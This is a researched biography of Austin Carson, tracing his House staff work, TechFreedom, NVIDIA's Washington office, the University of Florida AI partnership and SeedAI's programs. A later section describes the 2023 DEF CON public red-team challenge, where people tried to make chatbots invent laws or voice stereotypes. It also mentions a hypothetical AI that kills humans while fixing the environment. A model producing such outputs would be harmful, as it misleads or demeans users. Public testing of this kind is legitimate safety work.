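# Austin Carson: from congressional staff and NVIDIA to founding SeedAI

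## Congressional staff work and TechFreedom, about 2010 to 2018

Austin Carson is the founder and chief executive of SeedAI, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on public access to artificial intelligence (AI) and on AI policy. Before that he was an aide in the US House of Representatives, then the first executive director of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, and then the person who set up the Washington government affairs office of the chip maker NVIDIA. In outline:

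- About mid-2010 to early February 2017: House staff, including posts with two Texas Republicans, Rep. Blake Farenthold (from about June 2015) and Rep. Michael McCaul (until he left).
- February 2017 to about early 2018: executive director of TechFreedom.
- About 2018 to 2021: government affairs at NVIDIA, for three and a half years.
- October 2021 to the present: SeedAI.

The start date of about 2010 is an estimate, counted back from the "like six and a half years" Carson said he spent on Capitol Hill. He said this in Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022), a talk to public-affairs professionals.

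The legislative director in a House member's personal office is the senior aide who runs its policy and legislative work. The director divides issues among junior staff, prepares the member for votes, and works on the text of bills. A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, such as cybersecurity or AI. It can hold briefings and draw attention to a subject, but it has none of a committee's formal power over bills. Government affairs is a company's work of informing and influencing lawmakers and officials, and registered lobbying is one part of it. In the Quorum talk, Carson guessed that lobbying had never made up more than "some 3%" of what he did, though he admitted he had no real idea of the number.

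### The standard biography

Most institutions that introduce Carson use the same text. Wilson Center's *Austin Carson*, Stanford HAI's *Austin Carson* and NVIDIA's *Austin Carson* match almost word for word on his life before NVIDIA. SXSW's *Austin Carson*, from the Austin technology and arts festival, has the same sentences above a notice that participants generate the programming descriptions. Carson or his staff probably wrote the original. The four profiles therefore count as one source, and their agreement is not evidence for any particular claim in it.

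According to his SeedAI-era biography, Carson was legislative director for McCaul and executive director of an organization listed as the Technology Freedom Institute. It also credits him with co-founding the Congressional Tech Staff Association, "co-leading" two congressional caucuses, and being a founding fellow of the Internet Law and Policy Foundry. The biography is the only source for the fellowship. Most of the other claims have additional evidence of varying quality, the best being a 2015 House payroll record and TechFreedom's announcement of his hiring. The announcement is older and more specific than the biography, though much of its detail presumably also came from Carson.

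The standard text doesn't mention Farenthold, and its job title for Carson is out of date in places. Lawfare's *Austin Carson* lists him as "founder and CEO" of SeedAI, while older versions list him as "Founder and President."

### In the House

Carson described his early career in *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, a 2022 episode of Niki Christoff's technology podcast, Tech'ed Up. Christoff introduced him as a former journalism major, and he did not correct her. He started on Capitol Hill in communications. He said he was the "token nerd" in every office he worked in, and that his first legislative director grew so tired of hearing about technology that he asked Carson to take over the office's technology policy. From then on, Carson's work focused increasingly on technology.

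He did not name that office, and neither do his biographies. It was probably not Farenthold's. Six and a half years before February 2017 is about August 2010, some months before Farenthold entered Congress in January 2011, but Carson's figure was approximate. The payroll is better evidence. LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Blake Farenthold (R-Texas, 27th)*, which reproduces official House salary data, lists an Austin F. Carson as "Policy Adviser" from June 1 to September 30, 2015, with pay of $14,933.42. Most of the other entries for that quarter begin on July 1. His begins a month earlier, which suggests that he joined the office on June 1 and that his first month's pay was recorded in the next quarter's accounts. If so, he spent nearly five of his years in the House working for an employer or employers that no published account of him identifies.

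The same record lists sixteen people who were paid by Farenthold's office at some point in that quarter, including a deputy chief of staff, a legislative director, a legislative assistant and a legislative correspondent. Carson was an issue specialist, and someone else ran the legislative work. TechFreedom later gave his title as "senior policy advisor," so either he was promoted after September 2015 or the later title was inflated.

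Farenthold was a natural employer for a technology specialist. *Blake Farenthold*, a profile by the Washington innovation policy think tank ITIF, lists him on the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, with interests in modernizing government computer systems and in patent and copyright reform. In his second term he opposed "patent trolls," firms that make their money by suing others over vague claims of infringement. Roll Call's *Jeffries and Farenthold at SXSW* reported that he and Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, urged the Senate to act against such lawsuits. That term ended in January 2015, before Carson's name appears on the payroll. TechFreedom noted at the time that Farenthold and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the ENCRYPT Act on February 10, 2016, to stop states and localities from weakening encryption.

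None of the published accounts of Carson's career credits him with the ENCRYPT Act, or with any other bill or hearing, and by February 2016 he may already have changed offices. His issues in Congress do suggest a connection to the bill. TechFreedom's *The Future of Tech Policy*, the page for a podcast he recorded there, lists them as encryption, cybersecurity and intellectual property, which is close to a description of Farenthold's portfolio. The lack of credit does not count against him, because bills go out under members' names and the aides who draft and negotiate them are seldom named publicly.

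Carson's next and most senior congressional post was legislative director for McCaul, who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee. Carson said on Tech'ed Up that he ran the legislative office and kept only technology issues for himself. His start date is unclear, but he was still with Farenthold at the end of September 2015 and left Congress in early February 2017, so he held the job for at most sixteen months. The standard biography begins its account of his congressional years with this post. The title is accurate, but he held it for only a small part of his time in Congress.

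Carson says he learned in those years how little attention a congressional aide has to give. In the Quorum talk, he sorted aides by their interest in new technology. Some love it, but even they have probably learned what they know from a few meetings and from preparing for a hearing or two, while following a dozen other subjects. Others would like to learn more than they have time for ("eyes are bigger than their stomach") and want a working knowledge and some reason it helps. The rest are indifferent. A good case can still persuade them if it serves the member, the office or district, or the aide's own career, but bringing the company's director of research to meet them wastes everyone's time. Aides also have to consider what the committee and party leadership want and what other members from their state are doing.

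He particularly disliked visitors closing a meeting by offering themselves "as a resource." He said he had heard the phrase about fifty times a week and later banned his colleagues at NVIDIA from using it. All this is recollection from 2022, polished for an audience that wanted tips, but it agrees with something he wrote much nearer the time. While at TechFreedom, he answered a questionnaire from TheBridge, a Washington networking group, titled *Austin Carson*. In it, he called his knowledge of what staffers found helpful or frustrating in outside groups "invaluable" to his work at TechFreedom.

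### The staff association and the caucuses

While working in the House, Carson helped found the Congressional Tech Staff Association. TechFreedom, his new employer, described it in 2017 as a "uniquely bipartisan organization" for dialogue on technology policy across the ideological spectrum, but did not give a founding date or name the other founders. Technology policy in a House office often falls to one aide with many other duties, and an association lets those aides meet their counterparts in other offices and in the other party.

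It also gives outsiders a single place to bring an expert or a briefing. Carson made that argument as someone outside Congress in the Quorum talk, where he urged public-affairs staff to put real effort into the association and the AI caucus, which he called coordinating bodies. He thought a new technology gave such groups an unusual opening. When few people on the Hill know much about a subject and the parties have not yet taken positions on it, he said, someone who has done the groundwork can "to some extent overcome partisanship." He presented this as a lesson from experience but gave no example from his own years as an aide.

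The standard biography has Carson "co-leading" the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus and the Congressional High Tech Caucus, but only members of Congress chair caucuses. Carson most likely did the staff work for a member who held a leading position, which would have meant arranging briefings, finding speakers, recruiting other offices and dealing with the co-chair's aide. The House has a similar arrangement for its official staff groups. *119th Congress Congressional Staff Organizations (CSOs)* (2025), from the Committee on House Administration Democrats, lists members of Congress as the officers of even those associations that are for aides, with the aides' names underneath as "designees." The list does not cover the two caucuses, so it supports this reading only by analogy. People in Washington would probably understand "co-leading" this way, but readers elsewhere could easily think Carson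 held a position that is open only to members.

The 2017 announcement mentions the staff association but neither caucus, although there was good reason to advertise his standing in Congress. The account of his work with the caucuses therefore depends on the biography.

### TechFreedom

TechFreedom announced Carson's appointment on January 31, 2017, and said he would leave the Hill the following week. This places his departure in 2017, although he has sometimes been imprecise about the year, and his references to 2016 in interviews can suggest that he left then.

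TechFreedom was six years old and had not had an executive director before Carson. Berin Szoka, a lawyer, had launched it in 2011 and still ran it as president. According to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, Szoka had earlier directed a center for internet freedom at the Progress and Freedom Foundation and been involved with a blog that favored deregulating the internet. TechFreedom said Carson would manage its growth, expand its teaching programs for policymakers, and continue working on issues such as financial technology, emerging technology and cybersecurity. Szoka said he wanted someone who could build coalitions "across traditional lines."

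TechFreedom favored free markets in regulation and civil liberties in surveillance. In the weeks around Carson's arrival, it joined other free-market organizations in asking Congress to soften federal rules on e-cigarettes and pass the Global Trade Accountability Act. It also argued that only a bipartisan act of Congress could resolve the long fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. On encryption, it sided with privacy campaigners. In TechFreedom's January 2016 statement, *Global Leaders Must Support Strong Encryption*, its policy counsel Tom Struble said "There's no middle ground," arguing that criminals can exploit any weakness that a government demands for its own use.

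It is hard to tell how far Carson shared these views, because he left so little from this period in his own words. In the announcement he promised the "open, collaborative style" of his time in Congress. The podcast episode covered his lessons from the Hill, the direction of technology policy and how a think tank can encourage dialogue between the parties. He told TheBridge that TechFreedom took expertise from the technical world, added legal and philosophical analysis, and translated the result for policymakers. These remarks are about method and do not commit him to a position on net neutrality, trade or e-cigarettes, and managing the organization does not show that he shared its opinions.

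His answer about what Washington could teach Silicon Valley does sound like his later work: "Ignore large chunks of the population at your peril."

TechFreedom appears in Carson's biographies as the "Technology Freedom Institute." ProPublica's *Techfreedom*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax filings, lists both names for one organization. The page for his TechFreedom podcast also gives his title as executive director but does not say when he left. He says he spent three and a half years at NVIDIA before he launched SeedAI in October 2021, which would fit a departure from TechFreedom early in 2018, after about a year there. He told the Quorum audience that he had been executive director "for a bit."

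### Becoming interested in AI

Carson dates his interest in AI to 2016. On Tech'ed Up, he said that he was reading deeply about it by about the time he left Congress. AI caught his attention by appearing in products that people already used, and he mentioned Netflix's recommendations, Google, Amazon and Twitter. He left in February 2017, so he must have begun this reading while he was still McCaul's legislative director, some time before McCaul took a leading part in the Congressional AI Caucus.

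No document from the time confirms the date. The January 2017 announcement does not mention AI, unless "emerging technology" was meant to include it, and the podcast page lists his subjects as encryption, cybersecurity and intellectual property. An interest he pursued in his own reading would not necessarily appear in either place, so its absence does not contradict his account. He does not claim to have been an expert. In the Quorum talk, he recalled being "the AI guy" and feeling embarrassed at how little he knew compared with the specialists, though he did not say which job he held at the time.

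By Carson's account, he soon wanted to start a project "not dissimilar to SeedAI," and one of his mentors advised him to talk to NVIDIA about it. The company suggested that he work there instead.

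## Setting up NVIDIA's Washington office, about 2018 to 2021

Carson took the job at NVIDIA, which designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first sold for video games that also suit the repetitive arithmetic of training AI systems. In the Quorum talk, he estimated NVIDIA's share of all AI training at "probably 80 and 90%." He also said he had worked with its technical and business staff to "stand up the government affairs department."

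These dates are estimates. Carson spent three and a half years at NVIDIA, so if he left when SeedAI launched, he started in about the spring of 2018. On Tech'ed Up he said loosely that he left at the end of 2021, which would make the start a few months later. TheBridge lists NVIDIA as his current job above answers he wrote while at TechFreedom, so the page doesn't help to date the move.

NVIDIA's profile of Carson gives his role as "DC-based government relations lead," a narrower role than setting up a department. By 2019 the company had a vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, who interviewed Rep. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, in *How the U.S. Congress Views AI* (2019), a session at its developer conference. So Carson ran the Washington side of government affairs, which had a more senior head. He was probably not the company's first contact with Congress either, since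 Ian Buck, who ran its accelerated computing business, testified before a House subcommittee on information technology in February 2018.

### Why a chip company taught policymakers about AI

Carson said NVIDIA's main value in Washington was "educating." Because the company sold to so many of the people building AI, its staff could see what others were making and where the investment was going, knowledge that few congressional offices had.

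NVIDIA was also open about its commercial reasons. Its *AI Federal Testimony Brief* presented Buck's appearance as a chance to guide the government's understanding of AI and "help shape the policies" that would govern it. The company used the hearing to ask for more federal research funding and faster supercomputers, according to its corporate responsibility report (NVIDIA, 2019). Much of that funding would go to computing, and NVIDIA was the leading supplier.

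In Carson's time the work consisted largely of briefings and conferences. In the year to January 2020, according to NVIDIA (2020), its experts briefed staff of the House Science, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Commerce committees. NVIDIA advertised a keynote by Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, for its November 2019 conference in Washington, along with a panel with officials from the White House and the federal standards agency, NIST. A subcommittee director from House Homeland Security, McCaul's old committee, was due to speak on cybersecurity. Carson's contacts would have been useful in arranging the briefings and the conference, but the company did not say who arranged them.

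NVIDIA's stated priorities changed while Carson was there. The 2019 report listed AI research and self-driving cars. A year later, workforce training and educational material for policy advisers had replaced self-driving cars. Carson later did similar work at SeedAI, though nothing shows that the change at NVIDIA was his idea.

### His method

In October 2022, about a year after he left NVIDIA, Carson gave his fullest account of how he worked. It starts with sorting aides by their interest in technology and considering what the member, the district and the aide each want. The rest covers what to bring them.

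Carson used to tell NVIDIA's lawyers that an explanation had to be "crackable and then accurate." "Crackable" is probably a transcription error for "grokkable," slang for easy to grasp; the same transcript renders SeedAI as "C ai." He meant that an explanation must be accurate, but must also let an aide see quickly what a thing is and why it matters to them, and that reading out a list of points from a marketing document does neither. This is sensible advice, but it gives the person explaining a good deal of power. A chip company will find it easiest to explain clearly why more chips are needed, and an aide with a dozen other subjects to follow can't easily tell what that explanation has left out.

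Carson also told the audience never to underestimate constituents. The usual practice is to bring a trade association member from the district. He wanted instead to find people there who were already doing what the member of Congress hoped to encourage, identify local opportunities with them, and get them interested in the project. He admitted this was a "heavier lift."

He also advised looking for small changes, such as a line in a bill about how to test a system, or which agencies take part in a program and how many staff they get. He thought such details had unusually large effects in a young field, and that people could often settle them without a partisan fight. He did not name any bill he had influenced this way at NVIDIA.

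### The lobbying record

Carson does not appear to have been a registered lobbyist at NVIDIA. In its 2019 and 2020 reports and in NVIDIA (2021), which together cover the three years to January 2021, the company said it had done no lobbying that required registration under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. For the year to January 30, 2022, which includes his last months there, it reported "no reportable lobbying expenditures," according to extracts from its reports in *NVIDIA Corp*. Together, these reports cover his whole time at the company.

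The Act covers only part of what a government affairs office does. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that employer on lobbying over a three-month period. Testifying to a committee is not a lobbying contact, nor is explaining how a neural network works without reference to any bill or policy. Trade associations such as the Semiconductor Industry Association also report their lobbying under their own names. NVIDIA said it had helped develop and advocate that association's policy plan, which called for substantial federal spending on research and the workforce.

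If Carson's guess of 3% is anywhere near right, he was far below the threshold. But the figure is a poor measure of influence. Carson himself said that with enough early groundwork, "you can get ahead of lobbying," because the process then needs little further attention. By that account, education can replace some lobbying. NVIDIA took the same view, listing its briefings under "public policy engagement," which it said enabled it to "affect government action" on issues that directly affected its business.

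A good example is *AI for America* (2020), the one article that Carson signed on the company's blog. It reports on a conference panel with McNerney and two other House members, Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, and Will Hurd, a Texas Republican. Much of the article is about education. Kelly wanted to calm people's fears of AI, and Hurd wanted programs that taught programming skills without a full degree. The article also describes a resolution from Hurd and Kelly that called for investment to make GPUs and other computing resources available, and quotes Finkle in support. The two members had worked on the resolution with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It may well have been good policy, but it also proposed public spending on NVIDIA's main product. Writing about it on a company blog is not lobbying under the Act.

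NVIDIA's approach has since become much more conventional. It spent $4.97 million on direct federal lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Cherney reported in *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs* (Reuters, June 2026) that the company had given the top Washington job to Intel's former government affairs chief.

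### The University of Florida partnership

The NVIDIA project that mattered most to Carson's later career was in Gainesville, Florida. In July 2020 the university and the company announced a plan to build a supercomputer and teach AI in every discipline, and Carson later made it the model for SeedAI. The announcement, University of Florida's *UF announces $70 million artificial intelligence partnership with NVIDIA*, broke the money down as follows:

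- $25 million from Chris Malachowsky, an NVIDIA co-founder and a graduate of the university.
- $25 million from NVIDIA in kind, as hardware, software, training and services.
- $20 million from the university.

Malachowsky's share was presumably cash, since the university described only NVIDIA's share as goods and services. Much of his share may still have gone toward NVIDIA equipment, since Dailey's *Universities say supercomputer can bring big returns* described the machine as a $50 million gift from the company and its co-founder.

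Other sources give different totals. Joe Glover, the university's provost, called it a $100 million partnership in *University of Florida to Implement Artificial Intelligence Across Curriculum*. The University of Florida (2026), describing a case study of the project, gave $85 million, made up of the same two gifts, $15 million from the university, and $20 million in recurring state money for hiring faculty. Carson recalled on Tech'ed Up that NVIDIA and Malachowsky had given "like 70 or a hundred million dollars or something." Their gifts came to $50 million, so he was probably remembering totals that included the university's money.

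The supercomputer was an extension of the university's existing HiPerGator. The university planned to add 140 NVIDIA DGX A100 systems, containing 1,120 GPUs, for 700 petaflops of AI performance (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). According to the University of Florida, no other university had a more powerful AI machine when it started up in 2021, and it ranked 22nd among all supercomputers worldwide. Faculty at Florida's 11 other public universities could use it free for teaching and at low cost for research. When the university opened it to them (University of Florida, 2021), NVIDIA's director of higher education called the arrangement a "blueprint" for other universities. NVIDIA was therefore already promoting Florida as a model before Carson built an organization around the idea.

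The university promised to hire 100 more faculty members focused on AI, offer certificates and degrees in AI and data science, and write course modules for particular fields and industries. NVIDIA's training arm would help with the curriculum, and NVIDIA engineers would help install and run the computer. Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the university, would lead a program to develop standards for building tools that account for bias.

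The plans for minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black colleges, were vaguer, with no budget, number of students or deadline. The university said it would provide AI training and work with the Inclusive Engineering Consortium, which links engineering programs at such institutions, on joint research and on recruiting students to its own graduate programs. Carson presented this work as a major part of the project. In the Quorum talk he described "a lot of effort," with help from National Science Foundation investments, to adapt Florida's courses for minority-serving institutions, community colleges and others.

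### Who did what

The gift came from Malachowsky, who offered the supercomputer "out of the blue" and asked what the university would do with it, Glover said, according to Route Fifty's *How Florida is looking to build the ‘nation’s first AI university’* (2023). Carson also credited Malachowsky on Tech'ed Up, and joked that other people had started asking NVIDIA for free supercomputers. The university had to turn the offer into courses, jobs and a working machine. Erik Deumens, a member of its staff, told The Alligator, the student newspaper, that he had been helping develop the partnership since November, which would be November 2019. Carson remembered starting on the project a year or a year and a half before he left NVIDIA, so in 2020. Either he joined after it had begun or his memory is off by a few months.

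Carson's own role is harder to establish. He said "we" had worked out an arrangement for the state and the university to invest heavily in curriculum and staff, but he did not specify his part, and his name does not appear in the announcement. The endorsements in it do look like the work of a Washington office. They came from Senator Marco Rubio, an Energy Department official, an analyst at the think tank ITIF, the two chairs of the House AI Caucus, and McCaul, Carson's former boss.

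Two of the statements suggest Carson's involvement. The caucus chairs listed the parts of AI development as "computing power, data, talent, and partnerships," and Carson listed the same four in the same order on Tech'ed Up. McCaul praised the project and then said he looked forward to AI supercomputing at other research centers, naming one in Austin, Texas. This matches Carson's advice in the Quorum talk to find what the member's own state stands to gain. Carson probably helped collect these statements and may have drafted some of the language, but there is no direct evidence of either.

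Carson recalled that while he was still at NVIDIA, many congressional offices asked how they could do something similar to the partnership for their own districts.

### Results so far

The university's own figures show rapid growth. The University of Florida (2026) reported more than 200 AI courses, 300 faculty members focused on AI, and 14,000 students a year enrolled in AI courses. Of its spring 2026 graduates, 71% had taken at least one. It also reported more than $511 million in AI research awards since 2017, but the partnership can't account for all of that because the count begins three years earlier. These figures measure activity but don't show how much the students learned, what would have happened without the gift, or whether minority-serving institutions got what Carson hoped they would.

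ITIF's *Industry-University Partnerships to Create AI Universities*, a 2022 case study based on interviews with people in industry, academia and government, treated Florida as a model for the country. One of its five lessons was that such partnerships need an "appropriate and ongoing assessment program." ITIF was not neutral, since its analyst Hodan Omaar had endorsed the deal in the 2020 announcement and joined a panel at NVIDIA's 2021 conference, which Kontzer (2021) covered for the company's blog in *Hanging in the Balance*.

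NVIDIA has also benefited from its relationship with the University of Florida. The university bought its next supercomputer from the company for $24 million, Florida Politics reported. That is almost as much as NVIDIA's original contribution was worth.

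## Founding SeedAI and its first programs, 2021 to 2023

Carson left NVIDIA because he wanted to repeat the Florida partnership in other places and thought a company couldn't lead the work, which needed governments, colleges, charities and competing businesses. On Tech'ed Up, he called it "inherently such a big tent enterprise." A chip maker that offers to plan a region's AI investment also has something to sell the region. He told the Quorum audience that at a nonprofit he had no shareholders to answer to and could easily change his position if given a good reason. He also said he had jumped off "a gravy train" and wouldn't advise it.

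Carson launched SeedAI in October 2021. In a February 2025 talk, *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, he recalled that people in Washington found the subject oddly narrow, called AI "a rifle shot" and asked why he didn't start a general technology nonprofit. He said he told them AI was "the entire future of computing." The story flatters him, but his remarks from the time support it. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, he told the Quorum audience that AI already felt crazy and that "we are before the crazy part still."

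### The model

Carson's plan was to separate the Florida project into parts and reassemble them elsewhere:

1. Start with the parts Florida had combined: computing, data, teachers, money and local partners. Florida's data were health records, so the university also needed legal agreements to use them securely.
2. Find the people in a community who are already working on one of these parts, often without knowing about the others.
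3. Ask each organization for a specific contribution. Carson said this made SeedAI more than "a convening exercise."
4. Adjust the mix to the community's strengths and worries, and direct public and private investment to whatever is missing.

The name SeedAI comes from the idea that these parts, planted together, would grow into a local AI industry. Carson's example of an easy success was Shell, which had a project on predicting when equipment would need maintenance. Community college students were doing the same work, and someone only had to introduce them to the company. He also believed that everyone who contributes should be paid, because he had seen programs that gave people work without paying them.

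Money is the weak point, since few communities have a donor like Florida's. Carson was counting on the federal government to fill the gap, particularly through the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded semiconductor factories and authorized new research programs.

### Alignment and testing

By 2022, Carson was worried about the safety of advanced AI. He said on Tech'ed Up that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests, did not get "remotely enough energy." He thought most of the effort went into ethics and reducing particular harms, while alignment was a more general question that would also require people to define human interests. He expected the next big change to be an agent that takes a broad instruction, does many things on its own and reports back. In the standard nightmare, he said, people tell an AI to fix the environment and it kills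 all the humans.

His other complaint was about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. At one of NIST's public sessions on managing AI risk, he had watched a panelist say they would never agree to validate such a model. Another said it might be possible, but the model would be obsolete by the time they finished, and the panel then moved on. Carson was astonished that experts could admit they didn't know how to check "insanely powerful technology" while companies were rapidly bringing it to market.

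He wanted test beds, shared facilities where researchers, companies, standards bodies and community groups could study a model in the setting where people would use it. He said that listening to people around the country had made him realize he had never considered perhaps 20 to 40% of their concerns, which was one reason he wanted to include outsiders. The same computers and data could also help local businesses develop products, which would make it easier to win a member of Congress's support for a test bed than for a facility devoted only to safety research.

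### AI Across America

SeedAI's first large program was AI Across America, a series of local meetings with the Congressional AI Caucus. The caucus announced it as a "core initiative" to spread AI education, training and research, and promised to name possible outputs later. In the same announcement, Carson said a survey that SeedAI had commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult showed support across party lines for federal investment in a more diverse AI workforce.

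Carson's old boss, McCaul, was a vice chair of the caucus during the 2022 meetings. The announcement gave that post to him and Rep. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, under co-chairs Reps. Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez. In October 2022, Carson described McCaul as "vice chair and soon-to-be chair." TheBridge called McCaul co-chair in its account of a SeedAI event at SXSW, evidently the one in March 2023, so he became co-chair around the turn of the year.

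The kickoff took place in the Bay Area on June 2, 2022, with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). TheBridge's *AI Across America* (2022) advertised Eshoo alongside people from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Palantir and the advocacy group Black in AI. The discussions were off the record, and one of the five topics was the people and tools needed to test AI.

The Chicago meeting on August 4 was at the South Shore Cultural Center. TheBridge listed as speakers Rep. Robin Kelly; former Rep. Will Hurd, who was by then on OpenAI's board; and Erwin Gianchandani, the head of the National Science Foundation's new technology directorate. Another speaker was Tyrance Billingsley II, founder of Black Tech Street, a group in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that promotes Black economic development through technology. Carson said the question at Stanford was how the technology industry had gone wrong. In Chicago, he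 wanted to know what was already working on the South Side and what well-meaning outsiders had misunderstood.

Carson and McCaul promoted the Houston meeting in a guest column, InnovationMap's *Now is the time to plan for the future*. They cited the city's growing technology workforce as a reason for choosing it and mentioned that it was near McCaul's district. The column dates from the last months of 2022, since it describes the CHIPS and Science Act as recent and gives the title McCaul held before January 2023. The fourth meeting was in Washington. Carson includes it, without a date, in a list of SeedAI's work in *Written Comments*, which he submitted to a Senate forum in 2023.

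It is hard to say what the meetings achieved. They brought together people who could be useful to one another, and several of them worked with SeedAI again. In the Senate comments, Carson also credited SeedAI with "creating" a national AI consortium of community colleges in Houston, Miami and Maricopa County, Arizona. A year later, his colleague Denzel Wilson testified that Miami Dade College launched the consortium with the other two colleges and that SeedAI was a partner (*Testimony of Denzel Wilson*, 2024). Wilson's more modest account is more likely to be accurate.

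### The Generative Red Team Challenge

The Generative Red Team Challenge made SeedAI known outside Washington. It took place from August 11 to 13, 2023, at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Members of the public could red-team some of the leading language models, which means deliberately trying to make them produce harmful or faulty output. AI companies mostly did this testing in private.

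SeedAI organized the event with AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that hosted it at DEF CON, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and led the design of the challenges. Wilson said that SeedAI had begun working with them in early 2023 and held trial runs with Houston Community College students at SXSW in March and at Howard University in June. SeedAI says it played a large part in the design, but Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said he had designed the first prototype himself. Carson contributed most clearly by having SeedAI find students and others who would not normally attend a hacker convention and pay for them to come.

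In May, the White House announced the event in its *Fact Sheet* (2023), with commitments from Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. By August, Cohere and Meta had joined. The organizers' final list has eight companies that built the models, with Microsoft participating in some other way. Scale AI supplied the testing platform. Two of the eight had ties to SeedAI. NVIDIA was Carson's former employer, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was on SeedAI's board.

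Besides publicizing the challenge, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy gave technical help with its design, according to Alan Mislove, an official there. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the companies agreed to take part only after the White House got involved. Even then, they set terms that Cattell called "more constraining than I'd like."

Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt any of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to make up a law or express a stereotype. The laptops did not show which company had made each model. Judges awarded points but sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a model had failed when it ranked doctors above people in other professions. Carson told CyberScoop that people might one day do this work for a living, calling it "an industry waiting to be built."

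### How many people took part

The organizers reported 2,244 participants in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They had forecast more than 3,000 in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*, based on the capacity of 20 sessions with about 150 seats each. Mislove's "thousands" is consistent with the reported figure but less precise.

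Even 2,244 may be too high. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, define that number as individual participants, but the rules let people return as often as they liked, and the organizers had said they would not link one person's sessions. An artist who exhibited at the event wrote in Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming* that returning players got a new identity each time. It's hard to see how anyone could have removed repeat visits from the count.

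Participants and the models exchanged 164,208 messages, about half of them written by people. The slides round this to "nearly 165,000," but the press release headline incorrectly has "more than 165,000." Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702 (42%) as successful. The slides give 45.39%, perhaps because some submissions were never graded.

The slides list 220 "students from 18 states, flown in by SeedAI," the figure most closely tied to Carson. The press release describes the same group as community college students "and others," and Wilson called them students and entrepreneurs from Tulsa, historically Black colleges and community colleges. Black Tech Street's delegation from Tulsa had more than 60 people; *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (Shivaram, 2023) gives about 70. If the 220 include that delegation, as Wilson's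 description implies, about 150 came from elsewhere, not far above the forecast of 120 community college students. Mislove counted 16 community colleges, which is consistent with 18 states because not everyone in the group came from a community college.

Carson argued for bringing them because language depends on context, and a small group of testers "lacks the context of our lives." Shivaram reported that the organizers had planned an optional survey but collected no demographic information. The event therefore can't show whether a more varied group finds different faults.

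### The findings and the critics

The organizers' report came out in April 2024, two months late. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprinted its summary. The main finding was that successful attempts were often hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People who share their opinions and personal details with a chatbot may therefore steer it toward a false answer without meaning to. The models generally matched the tone of aggressive users and did not push them further toward extreme views.

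The report couldn't compare companies, because the data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer. The models were also at different stages, some with several layers of protection and others with little safety training. Carson was not one of the report's five authors, who included people from Cohere and Google. Both companies had supplied models. The partner companies saw the report before publication, but the authors said they had done the analysis independently.

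A week after the event, *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) argued that policymakers were expecting too much of red-teaming. Blili-Hamelin belonged to one of the event's partner organizations, and the paper agreed that the event had introduced the public to an important practice. But the organizers had said that the challenge reinforced all five principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary guidelines from 2022. The paper argued that red-teaming could help with only one of them, safe and effective systems. Red-teaming can reveal that a model discriminates, for example, but only laws and enforcement can protect the person affected and provide a way to appeal.

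The organizers' own slides partly support this criticism. They match each of the 21 tasks to one or more of the principles, but none to the fifth, which is about being able to reach a human instead of a machine. The slides do list tasks under privacy, discrimination and notice, so red-teaming can at least find problems in those areas, though protecting people from them would take much more.

SeedAI came closest to replying in September 2024, when Wilson told a Senate subcommittee that public red-teaming was a "valuable addition" to companies' internal testing and did not replace it. He did not discuss the need for enforcement.

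The event's successor addressed some of the practical complaints. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested one model from the Allen Institute for AI at DEF CON in August 2024. They could choose what to investigate, and a panel that included the model's safety staff paid them for flaws that the public needed to know about.

### Carson's advice to the Senate

In the fall of 2023, Carson submitted written comments to the Senate's second AI Insight Forum, which was about innovation. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, led the forums. Carson recommended that policymakers work directly with communities, build a national infrastructure for AI research, and create open platforms where the public could learn about AI and test it.

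The community recommendation largely restated SeedAI's approach. Carson's plan for open platforms went further than the Las Vegas event. He wanted the platforms to use open-source models, which anyone can download and study, and to run on any company's cloud computers. Communities could then hold their own tests and publish rankings of how well models reflected Americans' concerns. They would not need to negotiate with companies for access, but their tests would leave out the closed models that most people were using.

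Most of the comments concerned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared system of computing, data and tools for researchers and students. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a task force to plan it, with members from government, universities and private organizations, as described in the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). SeedAI hosted a launch event for that final report. Carson supported the task force's budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, and thought it would probably prove too low. (Wilson's testimony gives the same total in one place and "$2.6 billion a year" in another, which must be a mistake.)

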